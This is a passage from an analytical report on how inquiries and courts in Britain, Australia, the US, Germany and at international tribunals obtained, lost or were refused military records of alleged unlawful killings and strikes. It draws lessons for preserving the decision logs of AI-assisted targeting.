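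*£58m and counting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, reports that the inquiry had cost £58 million by September 2026 and had yet to publish findings. That month the ministry disclosed that it held a further 97 million documents. It later conceded that about 1,200 of them might be relevant, according to *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* (Barker, 2026). Haddon-Cave objected to the "somewhat casual way" in which the ministry had told the inquiry. The figure of 1,200 is the ministry's own, so the inquiry depends on the search methods of the organisation it is investigating.

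Testimony is also a problem, because a witness before a British public inquiry may refuse to answer a question if the answer could be incriminating. *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (Overton, 2026) reports that most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached would not answer, and that 10,000 photographs from controversial raids have been found. In November the inquiry's lead barrister said that some images, which appear to show Afghans shot in their beds, may be evidence of war crimes, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026). If these photographs reached headquarters with the original reports, someone could have compared the two in 2011.

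### An inspector who could require answers

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force is a statutory officer appointed by the defence minister. The office exists to review military justice outside the ordinary chain of command, but it is still part of the defence organisation, and many of its staff come from the forces.

The Inspector-General opened an inquiry in 2016, after the head of the army had passed on persistent rumours about special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal and a major general in the army reserve, led it. He could require witnesses to produce documents and to answer questions, even if an answer might incriminate them. In return, the law prevented prosecutors from using a compelled answer as evidence against the person who gave it, except in a prosecution for false testimony.

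Brereton needed this power because soldiers in small, close-knit patrols were very reluctant to talk about one another. His inquiry took four and a half years, interviewed 423 witnesses and examined more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images. It delivered its report in November 2020, and the Chief of the Defence Force published a redacted version within two weeks.

The Inspector-General's report found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. It considered 25 current or former members to be involved, as killers or accessories, and judged that none of the killings was a questionable decision made in the heat of battle. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so these were findings about what probably needed a criminal investigation, not convictions.

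Brereton found that staff routinely embellished operational reports and sometimes fabricated them, often so that a killing would appear to comply with the rules of engagement and would not attract questions from higher headquarters. Some soldiers carried spare weapons or radios, known as "throwdowns", to place beside a body before it was photographed. Officers who had looked into earlier complaints tended to assume that the reports were true, and they often dismissed Afghan villagers as seeking compensation or repeating Taliban propaganda. An inspector who had all the files but no other evidence could easily have reached the same wrong conclusions.

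The inquiry found no evidence that officers above the patrol commanders knew of the killings, although it held those officers morally responsible for what happened under their command. It is plausible that they did not know, since the reports that reached them were misleading. But the finding was convenient for senior officers, and some people were bound to doubt it because it came from a reserve general.

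### From compelled answers to criminal charges

Brereton recommended that police investigate 36 matters concerning 19 people. The government created the Office of the Special Investigator to do this alongside the federal police, and it began work in January 2021. Before its investigators could read the inquiry's file, separate staff had to remove suspects' compelled answers, because defence lawyers could have argued that the whole case was unfair if those answers had guided the investigation. The investigators then had to find admissible evidence of their own, including from soldiers who were now free to stay silent.

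In March 2023 police laid the first charge, accusing Oliver Schulz, a former SAS soldier, of murdering an Afghan man in 2012. Helmet-camera footage that Australian television had broadcast three years earlier appears to show the shooting. An earlier defence investigation had accepted that it was self-defence. In April 2026 police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier, on charges of murdering or ordering the murder of five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026) reports that he denies this.

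### How far the two cases can be compared

A defender of Northmoor could reply that comparing its lack of prosecutions with the 39 killings Brereton reported is unfair and proves very little. The military police had to find evidence that would convict a named person, and their suspects had a right to silence. Brereton only had to establish whether allegations were credible, and he could demand answers because nobody would go to prison based on them.

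That reply is right about testimony, but it does not excuse the loss of the server data, because investigators can copy a disk without making anyone incriminate himself. If anything, a murder investigation has a stronger claim to a server's contents than an administrative inquiry does. The reply also does not explain why Northmoor and Cestro differed, since the same police force ran both under the same law. Cestro's advantage was that it started within weeks of the raid.

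Independence from the unit mattered less than one might expect, since neither investigation answered to the special forces and both had soldiers in charge. But Northmoor lacked authority over other parts of the armed forces. Pughsley points out that a chief constable can order any department of the police force to release sensitive data to a murder team, while the provost marshal commands only the military police. A chief constable who needed another organisation's records would ask a judge for a warrant, and an inspector should have an equally direct route. The American inspector general in the Minab case has a formal right of access, but the defence secretary can block it.

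Technical ability also mattered, and the British acquired it late. The military police got approval to buy a £7.5 million computer system for digital evidence in March 2016, two years into the investigation. The public inquiry had to find suitable computers and vetted specialists before it could read the back-ups. An inspectorate that waits for a scandal before acquiring such equipment will give the people it investigates plenty of time that they could misuse.

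Two cases aren't enough to establish how much each of these factors contributed. But the deletion at headquarters shows that an order to preserve evidence is weak when the organisation under suspicion keeps the only accessible copy. A useful order would list the servers, back-ups and contractors it covers, suspend routine deletion, and allow investigators to make a copy at once. They could keep the copy sealed while lawyers argued about who could read it.

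The order to preserve records also has to come early enough. In the Loy Bagh case, headquarters normally kept video of a raid for two to four weeks, and the complaint that started the investigation arrived after seven weeks. The police asked for the footage promptly but learned that newer recordings had replaced it. An inspector who waited for a complaint would also have been too late, so the duty to preserve would have to begin automatically whenever a raid or strike kills someone.

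## National courts: the Reynolds accident report, the Hull inquest and the Kunduz air strike

An order to preserve a military record doesn't help a court that can't later read it. Judges can punish most people who refuse to produce a document, but they often accept a refusal when the document is a military secret. In Reynolds, an American suit over an air crash, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report although no judge had read it. In the Hull inquest, an English coroner could not play a cockpit video in open court without US consent. German prosecutors had far better access after an air strike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, but charged nobody. None of these cases involved AI, but the same rules would apply to the decision log of an AI-assisted strike.

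### An accident report that no judge read

On 6 October 1948 an engine of an American B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers died. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Secretary of the Air Force refused because the flight had been a secret mission, but the Air Force offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that was not classified.

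The trial judge ordered the government to give him the accident report so that he could check whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. This ruling worked much like an adverse inference, in which a court concludes that withheld evidence would have harmed the party withholding it. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

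American courts still use the test from that judgment. The head of the department that controls the material must personally consider it and formally claim privilege. The court then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the court should probe the claim. But once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private.

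The justices thought the accident report would probably refer to the secret equipment. They also thought the widows' need for the report was weak, because the survivors could have told them about the fire. They wrote that control over evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers", but under their test a judge may have to rule on a document using only a description from the party that wants to withhold it.

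The widows later settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### What the report contained

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the observers killed in the Waycross crash, learned through the internet that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and ordered the one on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear without describing it, and the rest was about the negligence behind the crash. *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes the report's conclusion that the bomber was "not considered safe for flight" because the Air Force had not complied with two technical orders.

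The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused in 2003. They then sued in a lower court for the difference between the award and the settlement, which with interest came to more than $1 million. They lost there too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit said in *Herring v. United States* (2005) that they had to prove an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court itself, and that the fraud had in fact deceived it. Because they accused Air Force officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements could not be read as truthful.

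The appeal depended largely on what "its" referred to in the Secretary's objection to disclosing the aircraft's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" meant the bomber, the claim covered engine trouble and was true. The judges preferred that reading, which the widows' own lawyers had also adopted in the 1950s. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2006.

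The government also argued that the report did contain sensitive facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Herring v. United States* cites the trial court's finding that the project needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. It was well known that a B-29 could do both, but the project's need for these abilities might have given a spy a hint about the equipment. The report also described the B-29's mechanical faults and their remedies.

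The appeal court was probably right that the families had not proved fraud. Its ruling does not make the 1953 decision easier to defend, because the trial judge could have read the report in an afternoon and decided whether to release the passages about the engine and withhold those about the mission. Nobody compared the two sets of passages until half a century after the widows' case closed.

### Suits over air strikes today

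Relatives of people killed in an American air strike abroad face other obstacles before the state secrets privilege comes up. The statute the widows used excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from wartime combat, so the Minab families would need another legal basis. They would then face the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding.

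In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this doctrine to a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners denied any link to terrorism or chemical weapons. The court held that it could not judge whether the attack had been a mistake. In 2017 it dismissed a suit over a 2012 drone strike in Yemen for the same reason, although the victims' relatives wanted only a declaration that the strike had been unlawful.

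The political question doctrine ends a suit before anyone examines the evidence, so even a complete and well-sealed decision log would make no difference. The state secrets privilege removes particular evidence, and a suit can sometimes continue without it. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, faced both when he sued over what he believed were US attempts to kill him in Syria. A judge ruled in 2018 that the doctrine did not bar his constitutional claims. The government then invoked state secrets, and the same judge dismissed the case in 2019. An appeal court later ended it on the separate ground that he had not plausibly linked the attacks to the United States.

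A suit against a software supplier might avoid some of these rules, but not the privilege. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the privilege belongs to the government, and a private party can neither claim it nor waive it, so Palantir could not waive it by offering its own logs to a court. The government has also used the privilege to stop a suit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA transport prisoners.

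The justices in Reynolds relied on the surviving airmen's testimony as a substitute for the accident report, and such testimony would also be weaker in a case about AI. An airman who survived a crash can describe an engine fire, but an analyst may not know what data a program used or which targets it ranked lower. Relatives would therefore need the log more than the widows needed the accident report. Under the Reynolds test, that need would justify the judge in examining the government's secrecy claim more closely, but it could not override a valid claim.

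An officer on trial for the strike would be in a stronger position than the relatives, because in a criminal case the government may have to choose between disclosing evidence that could help the defence and dropping the charges. The widows argued that a similar rule should apply to them, but the justices refused because the government was the defendant in their suit, not the prosecutor.

### The ally's cockpit video

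In March 2003, two American A-10s fired twice on a British convoy near Basra, Iraq, killing Lance Corporal Matty Hull and injuring four other soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal* reports that the pilots saw the orange panels that marked allied vehicles. But they had been assured that no friendly forces were nearby, and after about five minutes they decided that the vehicles carried Iraqi rocket launchers.

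One aircraft had recorded the attack and the pilots' voices. The British Ministry of Defence held a copy, which its board of inquiry had used. In its statement in China Daily's *British paper reveals video of US "friendly fire"* (2007), the ministry said it had told the family that it had withheld some classified material, without specifying what. According to The Irish Times' *Soldier's killing by US pilot was 'a criminal act'*, however, the ministry told Hull's widow, Susan, that no such tape existed.

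Andrew Walker, the assistant deputy coroner for Oxfordshire, held the inquest into the death. The ministry would not let him show the recording, which it called "the property of the United States government". The ministry was applying originator control, the rule that the state or agency that produced secret material decides who else may see it. Walker adjourned the inquest, saying he "had no choice", as Press Gazette's *Sun splash sheds new light on US military disclosure row* reports.

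Within days *The Sun*, a British newspaper, obtained the video and published its contents. The Los Angeles Times reports that Walker received a copy only after the leak, while Press Gazette's *Coroner agrees not to show Sun video at inquest* says he received it a few days before. Even after the leak, the United States insisted that he not play the video in open court. He accepted the condition to spare the family further delay, so people attending the inquest could not watch the main evidence there, although its contents were already public. He said the Americans were wrong to try "to bind the hands of the coroners' court".

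On 16 March 2007 Walker ruled that the killing was unlawful and "in that respect it was criminal". He thought the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy and had broken their rules of engagement. But the Americans had refused to give him those rules or the pilots' training records and testimony, and had blacked out 11 lines of the investigation report they did provide. Walker had to work from the British rules and a written clarification of the American ones. He said he believed the full facts had not yet come to light.

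This is a serious weakness in the verdict. An American investigation had cleared the pilots, finding that they had followed the applicable procedures. Outsiders could not test that finding against Walker's without the rules and the missing lines. His ruling also had little legal force, because American personnel were outside his jurisdiction. *Matty Hull killed "unlawfully"*, a news report from the day of the verdict, reports that the Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, acknowledged that coroners could not compel the Americans to attend or release information.

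The usual defence of originator control is that allies will share less if they can't trust each other to keep secrets. British judges have taken this seriously without treating the rule as absolute. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner, while he was in American custody. The Foreign Secretary had certified that publishing them would risk serious harm to national security, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010). Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010) reports that the government accepted the result in light of disclosures in an American court and maintained that the judgment upheld the "control principle". A judge might be less willing to publish American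 secrets that had not already been disclosed.

Shared software could extend the problem from video to decision logs. If a British officer approves a target that an American program has ranked, several fields in the British log may contain American intelligence. The ministry could then object to disclosing those fields, as it did with the cockpit recording.

### What German prosecutors and parliament obtained

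On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, had live video of the scene from a surveillance aircraft, and an informant reported that no civilians were there. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, headquarters would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared "troops in contact", although his troops were not. Two American F-15s arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused, and at 1.49 a.m. the F-15s dropped two bombs on his order.

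These details come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), brought by Abdul Hanan, whose sons, aged 12 and 8, died in the strike. Nobody has established the total number of dead. An Afghan commission counted 99, including 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan found that 74 civilians had died. Germany paid $5,000 per person to the families of 91 people killed.

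Germany has no separate military justice system, so civilian prosecutors handled the case. They had no legal power to investigate in Afghanistan. But the Federal Prosecutor General, who took charge of the case, could examine:

- the radio traffic between the command post and the F-15s, and the aircraft's video
- the NATO-led force's classified investigation report, with all its annexes
- that force's rules of engagement and operating procedures
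- the German military police report, with 44 annexes
- 164 folders of files from the Ministry of Defence.

The German prosecutor also sent written questions to the armed forces and the ministry, and interviewed Klein, the sergeant who had assisted him and two witnesses. The Oxford coroner did not have access to the American rules or to most of the people involved. Originator control evidently did not prevent the prosecutor from reading NATO reports or watching video from American aircraft. This may be partly because he could read the file privately and publish a redacted decision, whereas a coroner normally hears evidence in public.

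Scandal may also have helped the prosecutor get the records. On 26 November 2009, nearly three months after the strike, the newspaper *Bild* reported on the military police findings, which the ministry had not shown to parliament. The next day, the prosecutor asked the armed forces for all their findings, and Franz Josef Jung, who had been defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from the cabinet. The armed forces sent a considerable number of reports three days later.

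The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, began its own inquiry in December. Under the German constitution, the Bundestag's defence committee can act as a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. Opposition members can therefore start an inquiry without a majority, unlike the minority in Congress after Minab. The committee can then summon witnesses, take evidence behind closed doors, and require the government to produce files. If the government refuses, the dispute can go to the Federal Constitutional Court.

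The committee reported in October 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules of engagement. Based on the information it had, it concluded that the strike was not proportionate and that he should not have ordered it. But it considered his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

### Why broad access ended without a charge

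By then the prosecutor had closed the case. He had opened a formal criminal investigation on 12 March 2010 and ended it five weeks later. Klein would have committed the relevant war crime only if he had been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. Klein said he had believed that only insurgents were at the river, and the prosecutor found this credible. He also judged the strike lawful under the law of war, which ruled out a murder charge. He treated any breach of the rules of engagement as irrelevant, because those rules protected civilians more strictly than the law did.

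The prosecutor and the committee reached different conclusions from many of the same records, largely because they asked different questions. A decision log can show that an officer was careless without showing that he knew civilians would die. The legal standard, which requires that knowledge, would also protect an officer who sincerely trusted a mistaken AI recommendation. A log showing a confidence score of 0.87 and no warning on the officer's screen would be good evidence for the defence, but a parliamentary committee could still use it to ask why the ministry had bought the software.

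Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate. The judges held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and unanimously found that it had done so properly. However, they criticised the early stages and wrote that Klein should not have been involved. His own unit was the first to inspect the site, where only a few wrecked cars remained and the bodies were gone, and he took part in some of the first interviews.

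The judges excused this mainly because the finding about his state of mind rested partly on evidence that "could not be tampered with". Investigators had immediately secured the radio recordings and the F-15s' thermal images. The judges also gave weight to the many independent reports on the strike and to the public scrutiny from the Bundestag inquiry. Their reasoning is a strong argument for sealing records at once, because later mistakes by investigators then need not ruin the case.

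However, the recordings proved less than the judgment suggests. People appeared as dots on the thermal images, and nobody could tell a villager from a fighter. Klein's belief that there were no civilians depended on at least seven calls to the informant, and only one officer, Captain X, was present when the informant's reports came in. The prosecutor's list of evidence includes no recording of those calls. Sealing the records would also not have exposed the false declaration of "troops in contact".

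Hanan also argued that the prosecutor should have examined whether Klein's assumption was reasonable and whether he had been negligent. The judges accepted the prosecutor's finding that Klein had taken all feasible precautions, which drew on a report by military experts from several countries. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021) welcomes the duty to investigate but expresses disappointment at the result, though the group is hardly neutral, as its founder was Hanan's lawyer. The objection has some force, because the Bundestag committee thought Klein should not have ordered the strike.

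### How a judge can use secret evidence

In the German investigation, the prosecutor had much more access to the evidence than the father, Hanan, did. Hanan's lawyer asked for the file on 12 April 2010, and the prosecutor closed the case four days later without hearing him. Hanan got access to the unclassified parts in September. A German appeal court then rejected his request to force a prosecution, partly because he had not thoroughly discussed evidence such as the radio transcript and the F-15 video. The court also said it was unclear which evidence he had been able to see. The human rights judges accepted this outcome, but it is hard to see how anyone could thoroughly discuss classified evidence without access to it.

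Courts can reduce this unfairness without publishing the secrets. The simplest way is for a judge to read the record in private, as the trial judge in Reynolds wanted to do. Very few extra people then learn the secrets, but the judge hears only the government's explanation. In the invented warehouse case, the judge might accept that the lorry traffic looked suspicious, when the owner could have explained that it was the grain harvest.

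It also matters whether the judge can rely on a document after reading it. In Britain a minister can sign a public interest immunity certificate, which asks a court to keep a document out of a case because disclosure would harm the public. If an English coroner upholds the certificate, the coroner normally has to reach a conclusion without the document. A higher court may make the decision instead. In 2016 the Home Secretary asked the High Court to let her withhold documents from an inquest. The parties called the application unprecedented, according to Cranston in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v HM Senior Coroner*. A public inquiry with closed hearings avoids having to exclude the document because its chair can base findings on secret evidence, but the families still can't challenge evidence they haven't heard.

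Security-cleared advocates are meant to supply that challenge. British courts call them special advocates, and since 2013 judges have been able to use them in closed hearings in ordinary civil cases. The advocate reads the secret evidence, questions witnesses and argues for the excluded party. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. An advocate for the warehouse owner could attack the eleven-day-old satellite image but could not ask the owner what the lorries were carrying. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

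A court can provide some of that knowledge through a substitute summary, which British lawyers call a gist. In Northern Ireland the coroner Louisa Fee upheld a minister's certificate for certain documents but decided to disclose gists of them. The resulting dispute reached the UK Supreme Court in *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State*. A minister may fear that even a short summary will reveal a source, while the families worry that it will leave out whatever would help them most. The Dutch prosecutors in the Hawija case received an edited video without realising it was a compilation, so a judge should always compare a summary with the original.

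If the armed force had sealed the log with a hash tree, the court could instead give the families some of the original fields, which their lawyers could check for changes. The judge would still have to read the withheld fields, in case the force had offered only the harmless ones.

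## International courts: Croatia's missing artillery records and Russia's withheld combat reports

The German prosecutor in the Kunduz case could ask a ministry of his own government for its files. An international court has no government of its own and no police to search an archive, so it often has to ask for evidence from the state whose forces it is examining. Croatia told a United Nations tribunal that many of the artillery records it wanted had never existed. Russia told the European Court of Human Rights that its combat reports were state secrets. Both courts ruled without the records, but they differed in how freely they could draw conclusions from the missing evidence, because the tribunal was trying a general and the European Court was judging a state.

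### Why prosecutors wanted the target lists

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina, a region that rebel Serbs had held since 1991, in Operation Storm. On 4 and 5 August its artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac, and large numbers of Serbs fled. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, later tried Ante Gotovina, the general who had commanded the southern part of the operation; Mladen Markač, who led the special police; and Ivan Čermak, who commanded the garrison at Knin. Prosecutors accused all three of joining a plan to drive the Serbs out for good, with the shelling as one of its main methods.

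The shelling was a crime if the gunners targeted the towns themselves, but not if they aimed at military objectives inside them and kept the expected civilian harm within legal limits. Investigators cannot tell from a crater which they did, because a shell that lands in a garden 300 metres from a barracks may have been aimed at the barracks, at a lorry on the road or at the neighbourhood. Artillery units can record details that would distinguish these cases, such as the coordinates they fired at, the time, the number of rounds and an observer's corrections.

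Such records became more important because Gotovina, in his written order of 2 August 1995, told his units to put the four towns "under artillery fire" without saying what in them to hit. According to the ICTY's appeal judgment (2012), Marko Rajčić, the chief of artillery in Gotovina's district, testified that this meant targets the army had already identified, while Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery officer, thought that units might have taken it as permission to fire at random. The target lists that reached each battery could have shown which reading the gunners followed.

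### Three years of requests

At a hearing before the ICTY (2008), Croatian officials said the first request for access to the defence archives came in November 2006 and the request for artillery documents on 15 May 2007. In June 2008 the prosecutors asked the judges to order Croatia to produce them. SENSE's *Prosecutor*, a report by a news agency that covered the tribunal, puts the missing papers at 370 military documents and about 200 police documents. The prosecutors suspected that somebody had "removed or secreted" them, and pointed to an operation that Croatian intelligence began in 1996 to keep incriminating papers from the tribunal.

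Croatia rejected the accusation. Its representatives told the judges that the country had already handed over 19,500 documents from the defence ministry, and that poorly trained officers had kept bad records during the war. They also said the tribunal's investigators could read an archive's registers, order files from them, and then go to the shelf and "look left or right" for anything else they needed. The Dutch commission on Hawija never had this kind of access. It would have helped investigators find files that a careless search had missed, but the prosecutors suspected that the important papers were no longer in the archives.

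In September 2008 the judges put off deciding whether to issue a binding order to produce the documents. They ordered Croatia to broaden its search, hand over whatever it found, and report in detail on its efforts, including, if possible, who had held the documents. The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010) records that Croatia then supplied almost all the missing police documents and, over the next two years, filed 18 reports.

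The artillery documents were a harder case, because Croatia's main answer was that many of them had never existed. For one artillery group this was convincing. The prosecutors had assumed that the group reported to its superiors twice a day, and interviews had not settled the question. But the surviving reports were numbered consecutively, one for each day, and at a hearing before the ICTY (2009) the prosecutors accepted that there had been no others. Elsewhere Croatia had only the word of former officers, some of whom said they had reported by telephone or kept everything in a private notebook.

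By the time of that hearing, in December 2009, the prosecutors were looking for 63 documents. *Prosecutors Reduce Request for Croatian Army Papers*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, describes this as a cut from 370. That comparison makes Croatia's explanations look more successful than they were, because much of the original list consisted of copies. The presiding judge, Alphons Orie, counted 328 documents on it, or 158 without the duplicates. He spent so long matching reference numbers that he called the session "an accountancy hearing", according to SENSE's *‘Accountancy Hearing’ About Artillery Documents*.

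Croatia also had a strong reason to be seen searching. It wanted to join the European Union, and talks on its judiciary could not start until the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz, reported favourably on its cooperation. On 3 December 2009 Brammertz told the UN Security Council that Croatia had fallen short. Within a week, IWPR reports, Croatian police searched the homes, offices and cars of people they suspected of hiding or destroying documents. They also raided the office of Gotovina's defence team and detained three of its members. The judges had to seal the seized material because it might have included confidential communications between lawyer and client. Such pressure can get an archive opened, but it can also lead a government to violate the rights of the accused in order to look cooperative.

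The pressure also ended for political reasons. EU governments opened the talks on the judiciary on 30 June 2010, after a new report from Brammertz, according to tportal's *ICTY rejects prosecution motion re. artillery logs* (2010). The judges had not yet ruled on the missing documents.

### Why the judges refused a binding order

The judges ruled on 26 July 2010. The tribunal's rules required the prosecutors to identify the documents, explain why they mattered and show what they had already done to get them, but not to prove that the documents existed. The judges found that the prosecutors had met these requirements but still refused the order. In their view, an order would serve no purpose unless they were sufficiently certain that the documents had been created, still existed and were accessible to Croatia.

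They went through the list item by item, and the table gives some examples. TRS-1 and TRS-2 were two of the artillery groups.

| Record sought | What former soldiers told Croatian investigators | What the judges concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of action from TRS-1 to its batteries | The commander was a maths teacher and didn't know how to write one | Uncertain that it was ever written |
| Attack orders from four groups to their batteries | Commanders gave them by word of mouth | Uncertain that they were ever written |
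| War diary or logbook of TRS-1 | One man said he had destroyed it to keep it from the tribunal, then said he had never seen it | Probably written, possibly destroyed |
| War diary or logbook of TRS-2 | One man said somebody had burned a diary in a barracks boiler room | Probably written, possibly destroyed |
| Artillery plan for the Zadar operational group | An officer last saw it on a wall on 8 August 1995 | Probably written, whereabouts unknown |

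The judges acknowledged that the army might well have used more orders and target data than Croatia had produced. They could hardly test the explanations, since most of the people Croatia had interviewed never testified in the case. But they credited the government with substantial efforts in recent years and left the prosecutors free to apply again if new information emerged.

The judges were understandably unwilling to order Croatia to produce a diary that may have been burned in a boiler. If Croatia had failed to comply, they could not have said whether it was defying them or telling the truth. Unfortunately, a document fails the test whether the army never wrote it, lost it, burned it or hid it well, so a state that wants to keep a record from the court does best if nobody can say where the record is. The judges, who called witnesses of their own during the trial, could instead have questioned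 people under oath about the TRS-1 diary, and the man who first admitted to destroying it would have been an obvious choice.

### Two hundred metres

In its April 2011 trial judgment, the ICTY (2011) acknowledged that it might not have received all the artillery documents. The judges' evidence included some target lists and reports, Rajčić's testimony, and accounts from observers and residents of where shells had landed. They measured the distance from each known point of impact to the nearest known military target. They accepted that the gunners had been aiming at the target if the distance was 200 metres or less, and otherwise counted the impact as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. On this basis they found that the army had treated all four towns as targets.

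The judges relied on that finding for most of the case, including their conclusion that at least 20,000 Serbs had been deported and their interpretation of the minutes of a meeting at which Gotovina and President Franjo Tuđman had planned the offensive. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18, and acquitted Čermak.

No witness had suggested a margin of 200 metres. Konings had said that for a different gun, firing from 14.5 kilometres, factors in the gun and shell could shift the impact by up to 55 metres, and wind, temperature and other outside conditions could each add 18 to 60 metres. Rajčić had given an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for one of the Croatian guns at 26 kilometres. Andrew Leslie, an officer who had served with the UN in Knin, thought that a first shot within 400 metres of the target was acceptable. The army had also used rocket launchers, which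 were less accurate than the guns, but only Leslie gave a figure for their accuracy.

All five appeal judges agreed in November 2012 that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt the figure. The trial judges had not linked it to any evidence or explained how they arrived at it. They had also applied it to every town, although the army's firing distance varied by as much as eight kilometres between towns.

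According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), three of the five appeal judges held that without the 200-metre rule, the shelling could not be proved unlawful beyond reasonable doubt. Shells that fell far from a known target might have been inaccurate, or in Knin, where military lorries and tanks had passed through, meant for moving targets. Some surviving artillery reports suggested that units had fired in the general direction of a town, but the reports were incomplete and partly in code, and the majority thought they proved little alone. The judges acquitted both men by three votes to two.

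The dissenters, Fausto Pocar and Carmel Agius, objected that the majority had rejected one standard without replacing it. SENSE quotes Pocar asking whether the right margin was 400 metres, 100 or zero. Agius thought an unlimited margin would make it practically impossible to call any attack indiscriminate. They had a point, because the prosecutors said some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any known target. The majority partly attributed the most distant impacts in Knin to the passing lorries, but accepted that there was no sign of moving targets in the other three towns.

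Some of the figures count against the dissenters, though. Gotovina's lawyers calculated that only 13 of the impacts would fall outside Leslie's 400 metres, and the prosecutors did not rebut this. According to SENSE, twelve military experts argued that only 4 per cent of the shells had missed military targets, even under the 200-metre rule. That percentage is less reliable because the trial judges had established exact points of impact for only a minority of the shells that hit Knin. The majority were right on the main point, because a court should not send a man to prison for 24 years on the basis of a distance that no witness supported. They are less convincing on the shells that fell furthest away.

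### What the missing records might have changed

A battery's firing log could have made the dispute over margins largely unnecessary. Without one, the trial judges had to measure from each crater to the nearest target they knew about, instead of to the point at which the gunners had aimed. An observer's timed report of lorries at a crossing would have explained a shell that landed there. Target coordinates in a residential street with nothing military nearby would have been very damaging to Gotovina.

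Nobody knows which of these the missing papers contained, or how many of the papers ever existed. Croatia told the judges in 2008 that finding them would help to show that its forces had obeyed the laws of war, which may have been either bluster or true. Even a complete set would have left the purpose of the shelling uncertain, because a log records the coordinates but seldom the reason for choosing them.

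The missing records only partly explain the acquittal. An expert could have used the manufacturer's tables and the day's weather to estimate how widely a particular gun scatters its shells at 26 kilometres, without any Croatian artillery diary. The appeal judges noted that the prosecutors had failed to offer such evidence.

### The combat reports Russia would not show

In August 2008, Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia over the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Georgia complained to the European Court of Human Rights about attacks on civilians. The judges asked Russia for its combat reports, in which military units describe their own operations. Russia refused, saying they were state secrets. The judges suggested that it submit extracts without the confidential parts, but it neither did so nor proposed another arrangement.

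Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to "furnish all necessary facilities" when the European Court of Human Rights is trying to establish the facts. A state owes this duty to the court itself, so a state can breach it even if it wins the rest of the case. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the court found that Russia had breached it. GYLA, an association of Georgian lawyers, describes the combat reports Russia withheld as important evidence that the court needed to establish the circumstances of the case.

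The finding did little to help Georgia's case over the attacks themselves. In its *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the events of 8 to 12 August fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, because neither side could control an area while the two armies were still fighting over it. The convention's ban on unlawful killing therefore did not apply to the shelling and bombing of those days, and the court never decided whether they were lawful. This meant it could not infer from Russia's withheld combat reports that a particular strike had been aimed at civilians. By 16 votes to 1, the court accepted jurisdiction over events after the ceasefire.

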